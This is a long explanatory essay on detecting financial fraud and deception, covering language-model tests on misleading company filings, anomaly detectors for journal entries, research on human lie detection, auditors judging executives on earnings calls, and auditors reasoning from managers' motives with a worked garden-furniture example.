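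The best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen that reasons before answering, recognised 24.5% of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised 4.1%, and the two DeepSeek models about 6%. Stronger models have appeared since, but the low scores may be due less to the models' ability than to the information they were given. A company that books sales too early can truthfully write that revenue rose and falsely add that demand was strong, and the paragraph may contain no sign of the falsehood. A careful auditor might also not call such a passage misleading without seeing the sales records.

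On another task, the models received the original figures, the corrected figures and management's explanation. Nearly every model called nearly every explanation misleading, and five of the eight scored 100%. All 34 explanations were misleading, so a program that always gave that answer would also have scored 100%. Neither task included honest companies, so neither shows how often the models raise false alarms. Qwen's 24.5% might reflect better judgment or just a greater tendency to accuse.

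In a third task, the models read a description of the misconduct and chose among five types of fraud. GPT-5.5 did best, with 52% correct, compared with 37% for always answering "revenue timing", the most common type. This is a modest result, since the description came from the enforcement case and the model did not have to discover the misconduct.

Researchers have also given language models the figures behind the filings. Liu and colleagues summarise a 2025 test that combined real financial tables with invented transactions. The models could identify some errors but struggled to explain them, cite the relevant accounting standard or complete a correction. Errors are also easier to find than fraud, because nobody has tried to hide them.

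### Scoring individual journal entries

A journal entry records a transaction by adding an amount to one account and taking it from another. Auditing standards require auditors to test these entries for signs of fraud. Auditors mostly use fixed rules, such as flagging entries that are large or made on weekends or near the end of the year, and these rules raise many false alarms. Anomaly detection replaces the rules with a score for how unusual each entry is.

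An isolation forest measures how easy it is to separate an entry from the others. Suppose a ledger has five entries, for $900, $1,000, $1,100, $1,200 and $50,000. The program picks a random amount between the smallest and the largest and splits the entries there. The gap between $1,200 and $50,000 takes up 99.4% of the range, so the first split almost always isolates the $50,000 entry. Isolating the $1,000 entry then takes two or three more splits, because it has neighbours on both sides.

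Real ledgers have many fields, so the program also picks a random field each time, and it repeats the process with many trees. If *h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate an entry, its score is

*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*),

where *c* is the average number of splits expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 entries. An entry isolated after 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. The auditor starts with the highest scores.

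An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress each entry into a few numbers and then rebuild it. Because the compressed version holds so little information, the network can only rebuild entries well if they follow common patterns. Suppose a company nearly always pays its phone bills from the bank, and the data represent the account on the other side of the entry as (1, 0) for the bank and (0, 1) for equipment. The trained network might produce (0.9, 0.1) for any phone bill. The squared error is then 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 for an ordinary bill, but 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 for one that someone has booked as equipment, as WorldCom did with its line costs.

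Rare but harmless values can produce large rebuilding errors. *Detection of Anomalies in Large Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (2017) therefore combined the rebuilding error with the probability of each value in the entry. It tested the combined score on two real datasets from large companies' accounting systems.

Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, show how misleading a high score can be. They altered 1.5% of the entries in four real ledgers, using five types of alteration, and ran nine detectors, including an isolation forest and two types of autoencoder. The alterations included extreme amounts, accounts that the company had never used, and pairs of accounts that never normally occur together. On the largest ledger, with 279,975 entries, three detectors averaged 98 altered entries among their top 100. But on average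 at least 95.8 of these were entries with never-used accounts. In the data format that these detectors used, a new account gets its own column, which doesn't fit any pattern learned from the other entries.

An auditor working through that list would find many strange account numbers and little else. A detector that compared each entry with its nearest neighbours found only a third as many altered entries, but they covered several types. That may be more useful to an auditor who does not yet know what kind of fraud to look for.

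The researchers also tested a detector that learned from verdicts on its own top-ranked entries, using an invented ledger with eight types of anomaly. With this feedback, it found 68.3 anomalies per 100 reviews instead of 40.0. The average number of types it found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0, so it had mostly learned to find more anomalies of the types it was already finding.

### False entries that look ordinary

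All of these methods depend on false entries looking different from genuine ones, and a competent concealer tries to prevent that. In the five-entry ledger, someone hiding $50,000 can split it into 50 entries of about $1,000, and the isolation forest will then flag none of them. The WorldCom entries were cruder, but a detector that used only the ratio of line costs to revenue would still have flagged nothing. Nobody designed Gronewald and colleagues' altered entries to escape detection, so they are a poor guide to this problem.

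Honest businesses also produce odd entries all the time, when they sell buildings, correct mistakes, change suppliers or have staff working on Sundays. In a ledger of 280,000 entries, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones would leave the auditor with about 2,800 innocent entries to check. Ranking entries by oddness helps only if the false ones are odder than the oddest honest ones, and anyone hiding false entries will try to keep them from standing out.

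It may be much harder to make a false entry agree with all the records connected to it than to make it look normal on its own. A real sale produces an order, a delivery note, a change in stock, an invoice, a payment and an entry in the customer's own books. A forger has to make all six agree, even though the customer and the bank hold some of them. A machine that could compare all these records might therefore catch a fraud in which each entry looks normal.

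Limited evidence suggests that frauds may disturb the relationships between accounting figures more than the figures themselves. In Walker's comparison, XGBoost found 27 frauds in the top 1% when it used financial ratios, which relate one figure to another, and 20 when it used raw figures. But the two models also used different amounts of information, and the gap is only seven cases over 20 years.

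Another test of whether people can fake realistic figures uses Benford's law, the observation that in many sets of real figures, about 30% begin with the digit 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. People who invent numbers might not reproduce this pattern. One of Walker's nine models was a score that measured how far a company's accounts departed from it. This score put only 10 frauds in the top 1% and did not reliably beat chance. False accounts need not contain invented digits, since a company can move a genuine cost to the wrong account without changing the amount.

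The most direct evidence comes from Gronewald and colleagues' invented ledger, which shows that current detectors barely use links between records. In 20 of its 102,429 entries, a payment referred to an unrelated transaction. The nearest-neighbour detector, which found the most anomalies in its top 1,000 entries, ranked none of these 20 higher than 4,641st. Two simpler detectors, which score the rarity of each field separately, found at least one example of each of the eight anomaly types within their top 1,386 entries, but most of the entries they flagged were legitimate. A classifier trained on entries labelled as normal or anomalous also missed the mismatched payments in its top 1,000.

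The cause is probably the data rather than the learning method, because all of these programs checked one row at a time. A program that followed each payment to its transaction might find the mismatch with a simple rule. But the four real ledgers in the study contained no links from payments to invoices, so nobody could have run that check on them.

Checking links also has limits. ACFE's survey found that many perpetrators forge some of the supporting documents. A manager who sets up a real supplier company can produce genuine invoices and bank payments for work that nobody did, and every record in the victim's system would agree. The best chance of catching that fraud is to check records the manager does not control, but an auditor may have no right to see them.

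### Auditors and models on the same records

At least one study has compared auditors with a model on the same records, though it was small and did not involve known fraud. *Autoencoder Neural Networks versus External Auditors* (Schultz and Tropmann-Frick, 2020) used a food company's ledger. Two auditors, each with more than ten years of experience, separately reviewed every entry in three accounts and marked the unusual ones. They could see how often each value occurred, so they had some of the same information about rarity as the model.

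| Account | Entries | Marked by auditor 1 | Marked by auditor 2 | Marked by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic revenue | 6,643 | 200 | 32 | 25 |
| Foreign revenue | 651 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| Expenses | 778 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

The two auditors disagreed a great deal. They both marked only 25 of the 207 entries that either of them had marked in the domestic revenue account. Auditor 1 was the company's own external auditor and may have known things that were not in the ledger. The two then met and agreed on a final list, which also had 207 entries for this account, so they apparently kept every entry that either had marked.

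The autoencoder found a large share of the entries on the final lists, as well as some unusual ones that both auditors had missed. But the researchers had set it to flag the 10% of entries with the largest reconstruction errors, along with any extreme amounts. In the domestic revenue account, this meant at least 664 flags, more than three times the number of entries on the auditors' list, so at least two-thirds of the flags were on entries that neither auditor had marked.

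The study does not show that the model detects fraud as well as an auditor. The auditors' opinions were the standard for judging the model, so the study could not show whether the model or the auditors were right when they disagreed. The entries the auditors marked also included honest mistakes and things merely worth a second look. There does not appear to be a published comparison in which auditors and models search the same ledger for frauds already known to the researchers. Such a test would need real or carefully staged concealment, honest records mixed in at a realistic rate, and the same documents and amount of time for both sides.

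## Judging from speech whether someone is lying

WorldCom's auditors had to judge what executives told them as well as what the ledger contained. When people credit investigators with intuition, they mostly mean skill at judging what people say. Psychologists have tested this skill for decades, usually by recording people who lie or tell the truth on instruction and asking others which statements are lies. The judges hear each statement once and have no records to check it against.

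### How often people are right

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 papers and reports in which 24,483 people judged whether 4,435 others were lying. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements lasting just under a minute. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They identified 47% of the lies (the hit rate) and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies (the false-alarm rate).

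Judges did better on truths than on lies because they called about 56% of all statements true, although usually only half were. In *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior*, Levine (2019) explains this truth bias with his truth-default theory. According to the theory, people cooperate more easily if they believe what they hear, so they passively believe it until something makes them suspicious.

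Truth bias makes overall accuracy depend on how many of the statements are lies. If the share of lies is *b*, then

accuracy = 0.47*b* + 0.61(1 − *b*).

Overall accuracy works out at 54% when half the statements are lies and 60% when one in ten is. Bond and DePaulo analysed 384 groups of judges, and in 343 of them exactly half the statements were lies, which is surely far more than people meet in ordinary life. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines their data using truth-default theory and focuses on this problem. The higher accuracy at a low base rate does not help an investigator, because with one lie in ten statements, only about 12% of accusations would be correct, compared with 10% for accusing people at random.

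Professionals do not seem to be better than ordinary people at judging whether someone is lying. In 19 studies, ordinary people and people whose jobs involve detecting lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, judged the same statements. The professionals did slightly worse, by 0.025 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the studies, professionals were more suspicious, calling 52% of statements true, while nonprofessionals called 56% true.

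There is also little evidence that a few rare people have a gift for detecting lies. The most accurate group of judges averaged 73% and the least accurate 31%, but these extremes came from studies with few judgments, where luck matters more. A later analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that individuals barely differ in this ability. If Cynthia Cooper could spot an evasive answer at once, these experiments give little reason to think she did it by reading faces or voices.

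One objection is that students telling harmless lies in a laboratory have little to fear, so they may show fewer signs of lying than a finance chief facing prison. The evidence is mixed. In experiments that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, judges distinguished lies from truths somewhat better when the speakers cared more. But comparisons across the whole literature showed no such advantage, and motivated speakers looked more dishonest even when telling the truth. On silent video, judges believed 54% of speakers with no special motive and 47% of those with one. An honest executive who fears an accusation may therefore look guilty.

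A more serious limitation is that the experiments leave out most of what people use to catch lies. When researchers asked people how they had discovered a lie, people rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. They had usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. The 54% accuracy rate applies to judging a stranger's statement on the spot, and much of an investigator's work is meant to avoid relying on such judgments.

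### What people's judgments depend on

Accuracy may be this poor because people look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs to find. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested both explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for judgments based on uncertain evidence, such as a doctor's diagnosis from symptoms.

In this model, a cue is anything a judge can perceive about a speaker, such as how much detail a story contains. Each cue has two correlations, one with whether the speaker is lying and one with whether judges think so. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, while 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Hartwig and Bond took the first set from an earlier review and calculated the second from 153 groups of speakers. These are some of their results:

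| The speaker... | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| seems ambivalent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| tells a plausible story | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| seems cooperative | −0.41 | −0.32 |
| gives many details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| seems nervous | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| makes eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

People judging whether someone is lying tend to interpret most cues in the right direction but give them too much weight. For 57 cues, figures were available for both the cue's correlation with judgments of lying and its correlation with actual lying. These two sets of correlations were correlated at 0.59. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.25 with judgments but only 0.09 with actual lying.

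Judges can also combine several cues, so Hartwig and Bond broke accuracy down into three parts:

*r* = *R*(lying) × *R*(judgment) × *G*.

Here *r* is the correlation between judges' verdicts and the truth. *R*(lying) measures how well a statistical formula can predict lying from the cues, and *R*(judgment) how well a formula can predict the judges' verdicts from them. *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it shows whether judges give weight to the cues that matter. The estimates were

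0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93.

Even a judge who used the cues perfectly, raising the other two factors to 1, would reach a correlation of only 0.36. In other fields where researchers have applied the lens model, formulas predict the outcome from the cues with an average correlation of 0.80, and people's judgments reach 0.56.

The 0.93 is less certain because Hartwig and Bond could not measure *G* directly, so they divided 0.21 by the other two estimates. This assumes that the variation in lying that the cues don't explain is unrelated to the variation in verdicts that they don't explain. If the two are slightly related, as in other fields, *G* falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Judges would still mostly be using the right cues.

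People who judge whether someone is lying do not appear to know which cues they rely on. In a survey of 58 countries, looking away was the most commonly reported sign of lying in 51 of them. Yet eye contact influenced judges' verdicts less than most other cues did, and it has no relationship with lying. Judges relied more on whether a story was plausible and detailed, which people seldom mention when asked how they spot liars. This is the most direct evidence that lie detection has a tacit element, since people's judgments follow valid cues better than their stated beliefs do.

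Intuition is not much of a skill here, though. The judges in these studies were mostly ordinary people, and their 54% accuracy already includes whatever intuition contributes. The cue most strongly tied to being judged a liar was seeming incompetent, which had almost no relationship with lying, although only three small studies had measured that relationship. Some cues, such as plausibility, are also impressions. People may rate a story as less plausible because they already doubt the speaker, which would make the cue look more influential than it was.

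Hartwig and Bond put this knowledge in a table, but writing it down doesn't help much. Courses that teach people the valid cues have produced small improvements or none, presumably because people already use most of those cues. In one experiment, training in made-up cues improved accuracy slightly, as did training in real ones, so the gains may have come from trainees paying more attention.

Researchers disagree about which cues are valid. *What have we learned about cues to deception?* (Luke, Giolla and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 scientists who study the subject. The only point on which more than 80% agreed was that looking away is not generally a sign of lying. Developers therefore have no agreed list of cues from which to program a lie detector.

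### The claim that people detect lies unconsciously

Some psychologists make the stronger claim that people unconsciously detect lies better than their verdicts show. The best-known evidence is a 2014 experiment by Leanne ten Brinke and two colleagues. *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the experiment. Participants watched videos of people denying that they had stolen $100, half of whom had taken it. When asked directly who was lying, the participants did no better than chance.

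Participants in one study sorted words such as "deceitful" and "honest" into categories. Before each word, a photograph of a suspect who had either lied or told the truth appeared for 17 milliseconds, too briefly for participants to notice it. They sorted words about lying faster after a liar's face and words about honesty faster after an honest person's face. The researchers concluded that seeing a liar had unconsciously brought deception to mind.

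Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg reanalysed the data and could not tell individual liars from honest people by their reaction times. They tried many cut-offs, treating responses faster than the cut-off as a sign that the word matched the suspect, but accuracy always stayed close to chance. They compared this to guessing people's sex from their weight. Men are heavier on average, but the two groups overlap so much that many guesses would be wrong. An investigator has to reach a verdict on one person, so a small difference between group averages is of little use.

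Levine objects that the unconscious measure looked good only because the direct verdicts were unusually bad. In ten Brinke's team's two experiments, the unconscious measure separated liars from honest people by 0.32 and 0.27 standard deviations. Direct verdicts average about 0.40 in Bond and DePaulo's review, but in these experiments they were −0.23 and −0.01. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since other studies used different videos and these suspects may have been harder to read. Still, the unconscious measure has not beaten the accuracy that people usually achieve when they judge directly.

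Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, argue that people detect lies unconsciously, though they accept that the effects are modest. Calling someone a liar can damage a relationship or the accuser's own reputation, so they propose that people become aware of a lie they have detected only when being fooled would do more harm than making the accusation. As evidence, they cite studies in which people's skin temperature dropped as they watched someone lie, and others in which people judged more accurately after being distracted. Most of their predictions had not been tested, including that hunger and lack of sleep should make people better at detecting lies.

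In 2013, Marc-André Reinhard and colleagues reported that people judged more accurately if an unrelated task had distracted them from thinking about their verdict. The evidence for this has since weakened. Two other teams failed to reproduce the result, and Levine counts five experiments for the effect and four against.

Another method is to ask people about a cue linked to lying. Researchers ask whether a speaker seems to be thinking hard, for example, and count "yes" as a verdict of lying. Street and Vadillo (2016), in *Can the unconscious boost lie detection accuracy?*, point out that people can do well on this test without detecting lies unconsciously. The researchers have chosen a cue they already know is linked to lying, so anyone who judges the cue correctly will appear to detect lies. In about 80% of the studies in one review, this indirect method was less accurate than asking directly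 whether the speaker was lying.

So an auditor has little reason to trust an uneasy feeling over a considered judgment. The feeling may still be reason enough to check something, as it was for Cooper, because checking an honest person's figures does much less harm than accusing them. Levine notes that more than two dozen experiments since 2006 have produced accuracy well above 54%, nearly all by having people use evidence, motives or well-chosen questions instead of the speaker's manner.

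### Auditors listening to chief executives

Auditors may be better at detecting lies than general studies of lying suggest, because they know what a healthy business sounds like. Few researchers have tested this, partly because real audit interviews are private. Lee and Welker (2007, 2008) ran two studies using simulated interviews in which business students played the client. *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017) summarises the results of both. In the first study, senior accountants were poor at detecting deception, and training did not help. In the second, experienced and inexperienced auditors paid attention to different cues, but neither group did better than chance.

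Hobson and colleagues used real executives instead. After publishing quarterly results, many companies hold an earnings call, a public telephone conference in which financial analysts question the chief executive. The researchers chose ten calls from 2007. Five were by companies that later had to correct the accounts discussed on the call and also faced a finding of fraud, a regulator's investigation or a lawsuit by investors. The other five companies had similar F-scores, so the standard statistical model could not have distinguished the two groups.

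The 31 participants, mostly partners or directors, worked or had worked at several large audit firms and had an average of 24 years' experience. Each assessed four companies, using a short business description, the main financial statements and a transcript of the first few minutes of questions. Some also had the recording. They marked anything suspicious and then said whether fraud was likely. The researchers had told them half of the companies in the full set were fraudulent.

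About half of the auditors also read a short note on cognitive dissonance, which it defined as the discomfort people feel when they say something they know is untrue. The note said that this discomfort was a useful sign of deception in these calls, but not how to recognise it. After the researchers had dropped three judgments by auditors who already knew about a company's troubles, 121 remained:

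| | Honest companies judged correctly | Fraudulent companies judged correctly | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 24 of 29 (83%) | 13 of 30 (43%) | 37 of 59 (63%) |
| With the note | 21 of 29 (72%) | 23 of 33 (70%) | 44 of 62 (71%) |

Without the note, the auditors beat chance overall, but only because they were good at recognizing honest companies. They did no better than chance on the fraudulent ones. Hobson and colleagues suggest that auditors learn over their careers to avoid false accusations, which usually harm them more than missed frauds do. The note raised the share of fraudulent companies they caught from 43% to 70%. It may also have raised the share of honest companies they wrongly suspected from 17% to 28%, though that difference could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a greater willingness to accuse.

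The sentences that auditors flagged suggest that the note did more than make them more suspicious overall. In the fraudulent companies' calls, 465 of the 1,840 sentences that auditors assessed were about the subject of the fraud. Auditors with the note flagged 32% of these and auditors without it flagged 21%, while both groups flagged about 15% of the other sentences. If the note had only raised general suspicion, auditors who had it should have flagged more of the other sentences too. This is useful in practice because an auditor who suspects a particular sentence knows which account to examine.

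Experience may also have mattered. In a separate experiment, audit students who had done internships detected 50% of the frauds without the note and 47% with it. The experienced auditors could perhaps recognise answers that did not fit the business, which a student would miss. Having the recording made no detectable difference, although discomfort should be easier to hear than to read. The auditors may have been judging mainly what the executives said, as the judges in Hartwig and Bond's analysis often did, but the sample was too small to be sure.

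The result is less impressive because of how the researchers chose the calls. In an earlier study, three of them had used automated analysis to measure signs of dissonance in executives' voices. They chose eight of the ten calls so that this measure was high for the fraudulent companies and low for the honest ones. The other two calls showed the opposite pattern. The note therefore directed auditors to a sign that the researchers had deliberately made common among the frauds, and such a note might help much less on ordinary calls.

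The study also included only five fraudulent companies, so a few executives with unusual manners could have changed the result substantially. Dyck and colleagues estimated that roughly 10% of large American companies are fraudulent. At that rate, about 22% of the accusations would be correct, whether or not the auditors had read the note. Auditors who had read it would catch more frauds, but would also accuse proportionately more honest companies.

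Programs have done about as well as the auditors on calls of this kind. The earlier study, which Hobson, Mayew and Venkatachalam published in 2012, covered 1,572 calls, and David Larcker and Anastasia Zakolyukina published an analysis of call transcripts the same year. Hobson and colleagues put the accuracy of these automated methods at 56% to 66%, compared with 63% for the auditors without the note and 71% for those with it. Nobody had the programs and the auditors judge the same calls, and the auditors' calls were probably easier than average because of how the researchers selected them. The auditors, unlike the programs, could also read the financial statements. These figures give no reason to think that experienced auditors can detect something in an executive's answers that software cannot.

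### Language models judging human lies

A language model can judge whether a statement is a lie without any training on examples of lies. Early models did this poorly because they judged too many statements true. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, which tested models of the GPT-4 generation, Markowitz and Hancock found that people judged 59% to 64% of statements true, while the models judged 67% to 99% true. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that this truth bias persisted in models that reason before answering.

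In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) report 12 studies that used recordings and transcripts of people. The university news site MSUToday (2025) counts more than 19,000 "AI participants", but these were all one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, playing different characters, so they are far from equivalent to 19,000 independent judges.

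The model did best on statements about the speakers' feelings towards friends, judging 57.7% of them correctly. According to an earlier draft of the paper, it called 71.7% of these statements true. If half of them were lies, as is usual in such tests, it must have recognised about 79% of the truths and 36% of the lies. It therefore recognised a smaller share of lies than people's 47%, although its overall accuracy was higher than their 54%.

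In interviews about cheating, the model was biased the other way, judging more than three-quarters of the people to have cheated and lied about it. On a set of interviews where human judges are right more than 70% of the time, it did worse than chance. When the researchers used a realistic share of liars, its accuracy fell to 15.9%, presumably because most of the people were then honest and the model still classified them as liars.

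Gemini 1.5 Flash seems to have responded to the setting more than to the speaker, rating people who talked about friends as truthful and people who denied wrongdoing as deceptive. This is a serious fault in an investigator, because innocent people also deny wrongdoing. The model was small even when it was new, and current models are far more capable, so its scores are weak evidence of what a model could do now. But if Hartwig and Bond are right that most lies produce only weak cues, a better model will also have little success when it has only one statement from a stranger.

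Programs trained on labelled examples of lies and truths have outperformed people at detecting lies in text, according to Monaro (2026) in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. One program used in that study was right 90% of the time. This can be consistent with the weak cues in the lens model, which were averages over many situations. Levine argues that cues change from one person and situation to the next. A program trained on one kind of lie might learn the cues that matter there and then fail on another kind, so its 90% accuracy would not necessarily carry over to an executive's account of a missing invoice.

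The same study tested whether people working with such a program do better than the program alone. According to PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors because they don't want to accuse people of lying*, participants who saw the verdicts of the program with 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time, while those who saw the verdicts of a program with 54% accuracy were right 57% of the time. People were most likely to overrule a program when it was confident, especially that someone was lying. The researchers attribute this partly to people's overconfidence in their own ability and to the social cost of calling someone a liar. An auditor who receives a correct warning from software may well dismiss it for the same reasons.

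Knowing the speaker might help more than analyzing the words better. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges who had already seen a speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. *How large language models separate truth from lies by modeling the user* reports a much larger effect, but from a tiny test. ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were given 25 pairs of personal statements, one true and one invented, from a user they were familiar with, and each model picked the true one in 24 pairs. Choosing between two statements is easier than judging one alone, because exactly one is false, and results from one familiar user may not apply to anyone else. The models may also have compared the statements with information they already had about the user's life, which is more like checking a record than detecting a lie from speech.

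## Working out what a deceiver would want to hide

An investigator who can't tell whether an executive's answers are false can still ask what the executive would gain by lying and how the lie would have to work. WorldCom's finance staff needed reported line costs to stay near 42% of revenue. If an auditor had asked where they could put any costs above that, the auditor might have thought of the asset accounts well before June 2002.

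Some auditors seem to reason like this. In *Detecting Deception*, Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001) asked 24 partners in international accounting firms to review four cases, each describing a real company that had committed financial fraud. The partners did not know about the fraud, and many missed it, much as the auditors in Hobson and colleagues' study missed more than half of the frauds when they judged executives' answers without help. But a few partners consistently detected it.

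Auditors rarely encounter fraud, so it is not obvious how they could get enough practice to become good at this. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the successful partners learned their methods from the lies common in everyday life and applied those methods to accounts. In the researchers' view, the partners who failed knew the methods too, but could not apply them because their accounting knowledge had gaps or mistakes.

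The methods are a version of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent that acts sensibly to reach its goals. A person playing a chess computer gets little help from a diagram of its circuits, but can often guess its next move by assuming that it is trying to win. The stance works whether or not the computer really wants anything, so AI auditors can also use it to form hypotheses about another model's goals. A financial auditor who takes this stance interprets each oddity in the accounts by considering what the managers want and what they can do to get it.

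### The reasoning applied to one company

Suppose a company sells garden furniture to shops. Its bank can call in a large loan if annual profit falls below $4 million. The auditor first uses last year's accounts to estimate what each figure should be this year. Unpaid customer bills were 12.5% of sales last year and delivery costs were 5%, so both should have grown in line with sales.

| | Last year | Expected this year | Reported this year |
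|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $40.0m | | $46.0m |
| Unpaid customer bills | $5.0m | $5.75m | $11.0m |
| Delivery costs | $2.0m | $2.3m | $2.0m |
| Profit | $4.5m | | $4.2m |

Two figures don't match the expectations. Customers owe nearly twice as much as they should, and the company apparently delivered 15% more furniture at no extra cost. Each has an easy innocent explanation. Shops may be short of cash and paying late, and the company may have found a cheaper haulier. An auditor who considers each figure separately could accept both explanations and move on.

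The auditor then considers motive. The managers want to keep the loan, and reported profit is only just above the limit. If they invented $6 million of sales, real sales were $40 million, which would normally produce $5 million of unpaid bills and $2 million of delivery costs. Nobody will pay the $6 million of invented bills, so unpaid bills total $11 million. The invented sales would therefore explain both odd figures exactly. If the company normally keeps 40% of the sale price after paying for the goods, the invented sales also added $2.4 million to profit, which would otherwise have been $1.8 million.

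To hide the false sales, the managers would have to keep the profit margin looking normal. That means recording the cost of the goods they claimed to have sold, which is $3.6 million at 60% of the price. The furniture would then be gone from the stock records but still in the warehouse. The managers could forge invoices and order forms, but a haulier's bill for deliveries that never happened would be harder to produce. That would explain why delivery costs stayed flat.

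The last step is a test that would come out differently if the managers were honest. One innocent explanation for both figures is a large new customer that collects its own furniture and has a long time to pay. But that customer would have taken the furniture away. If the auditor counts the stock and finds $3.6 million more furniture than the records show, the new customer can't be the explanation. If the count matches the records, that is evidence against invented sales, unless the managers have moved the furniture elsewhere.

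An auditor who suspects fraud has a reason to count the stock even when the stock figures look normal. An anomaly detector that scores one row at a time would find nothing in those figures to flag.

### The computer model and its limits

Johnson and colleagues built a computer model that used these heuristics (rules of thumb), and it detected the frauds in all four cases. They then made a version for each auditor by adding that auditor's errors. These versions reproduced 84 of the 96 outcomes (24 auditors on four cases each), or 88%.

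The model got the same results as the successful partners on the same cases, using only if-then rules that people had written down. It had no access to anyone's face or voice, and no feeling that something was wrong. This matters for the question of tacit knowledge because expert skill supposedly can't be written as rules.

The 84 matches are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers took the errors from the same reviews that the altered models then reproduced. A model that contained an auditor's mistakes would be expected to usually fail where the auditor failed. Predicting failure every time might also have scored well. If, say, 70 of the 96 reviews had missed the fraud, that prediction would have been right 70 times. A better test would use an auditor's errors in two cases to predict the outcome of the other two.

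Luck could also account for some of the consistent partners. If every partner had an even chance of catching each fraud, one in 16 would catch all four, or one or two people out of 24. The model shows that the heuristics can work, but it can't show that the partners learned them from everyday lies.

The larger problem is that all four companies were fraudulent, so these cases cannot show how often the rules would flag an honest one. With only four cases, hand-written rules could also fit them all and still fail on a fifth. The study makes it plausible that much of the skill can be written down, but it falls well short of demonstrating a working fraud detector.

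### Noticing an oddity without suspecting a lie

Grazioli (1998), in *Errors in Detecting Financial Deception*, used the same theory to find out where detection goes wrong. Eighteen loan officers at a large American bank, with an average of 15 years in finance, each assessed one company applying for a $5 million loan. The cases came from real companies that had made themselves look more profitable, for instance by overstating the price of their stock or inventing assets. The officers thought aloud as they worked, and Grazioli compared what they said with the computer model's steps.

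Only four of the 18 recognised that the application was misleading. Six thought the company was sound, and eight thought it was having business difficulties. The officers had 48 chances to notice a manipulated figure and missed half of them. In 15 of the 24 cases where they noticed one, they either accepted it as a true description of the company or blamed it on something like weak demand.

The successful and unsuccessful officers differed in how they interpreted the manipulated figures they noticed, but not reliably in how many they missed. Successful officers misinterpreted a figure in 18% of the cases where they could have done so, and unsuccessful officers in 91%. Grazioli concludes that the key step is "coming to think" of deception at all.

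The conclusion is partly true by definition, since nobody can report that an application is misleading without first considering that it might be. With only four successful officers, the study could also have missed a real difference in how much people noticed. But it shows that the unsuccessful officers had often noticed that the relevant figure was odd, as WorldCom's auditors did with their chart in 2001, so more anomaly detection would not have helped them much with those figures.

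The bank's analysis software did not help with either step. Grazioli recommended that it highlight figures that depart from the company's history and industry norms in ways that suit its managers, and then suggest deception as a possible explanation. In 1998 someone would have had to write a rule for each suggestion. A current language model could probably suggest invented sales as a possible reason for flat delivery costs without such rules, because accounting textbooks describe the pattern.

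Getting a model to drop a mistaken suspicion of deception would be harder than getting it to suspect deception in the first place. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged most people who denied cheating to be liars, and in the test of company filings by Liu and colleagues, nearly every model called nearly every explanation misleading. A fair test of this kind of reasoning would give the model the company's figures and its managers' motives, include honest companies whose managers had equally strong motives, and count how often the model correctly settled on an innocent explanation.

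### Prompting auditors to think about motive

Johnson and colleagues observed partners who happened to use the strategy. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors’ Identification* (Simon, 2008) tested whether telling less experienced auditors to use it would help. The 85 auditors had worked for an average of 32 months, mostly at the four largest firms. They all read about a company that the SEC had acted against, with a list of red flags and eight financial ratios, and then listed ways the company's managers might be committing fraud.

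Before making that list, about half of them also marked the ratios that differed from what they had expected, named up to three goals that could lead the managers to commit fraud, and wrote down which red flags and ratios fitted each goal. They received no extra information about the company.

| | With the prompt | Without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected methods of fraud listed | 4.05 | 3.91 |
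| Of these, methods matching the real fraud | 2.26 | 1.61 |
| Average share matching the real fraud | 52% | 40% |
| Minutes spent on the case | 46 | 36 |

The prompt made the auditors' suspicions more accurate but not much more numerous, which is encouraging because a prompt that only made people more suspicious would have lengthened the list. The extra ten minutes may explain some of the improvement, since another exercise that made the auditors reread the material might also have helped. Simon also asked some auditors to write down their expectations before they saw the company's latest ratios. This did not help, perhaps because auditors form expectations anyway.

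Auditors who listed more of the right methods also proposed more audit tests that could have uncovered the fraud. That link is partly automatic, because they could propose up to three tests for each method they listed. But their ratings of how likely fraud was had no reliable relationship with the number of useful tests they proposed, so an auditor can be sure that a company is dishonest without knowing what to check.

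As in Johnson's study, there was no honest company. The same prompt might have produced equally detailed and convincing suspicions of fraud at an honest one.

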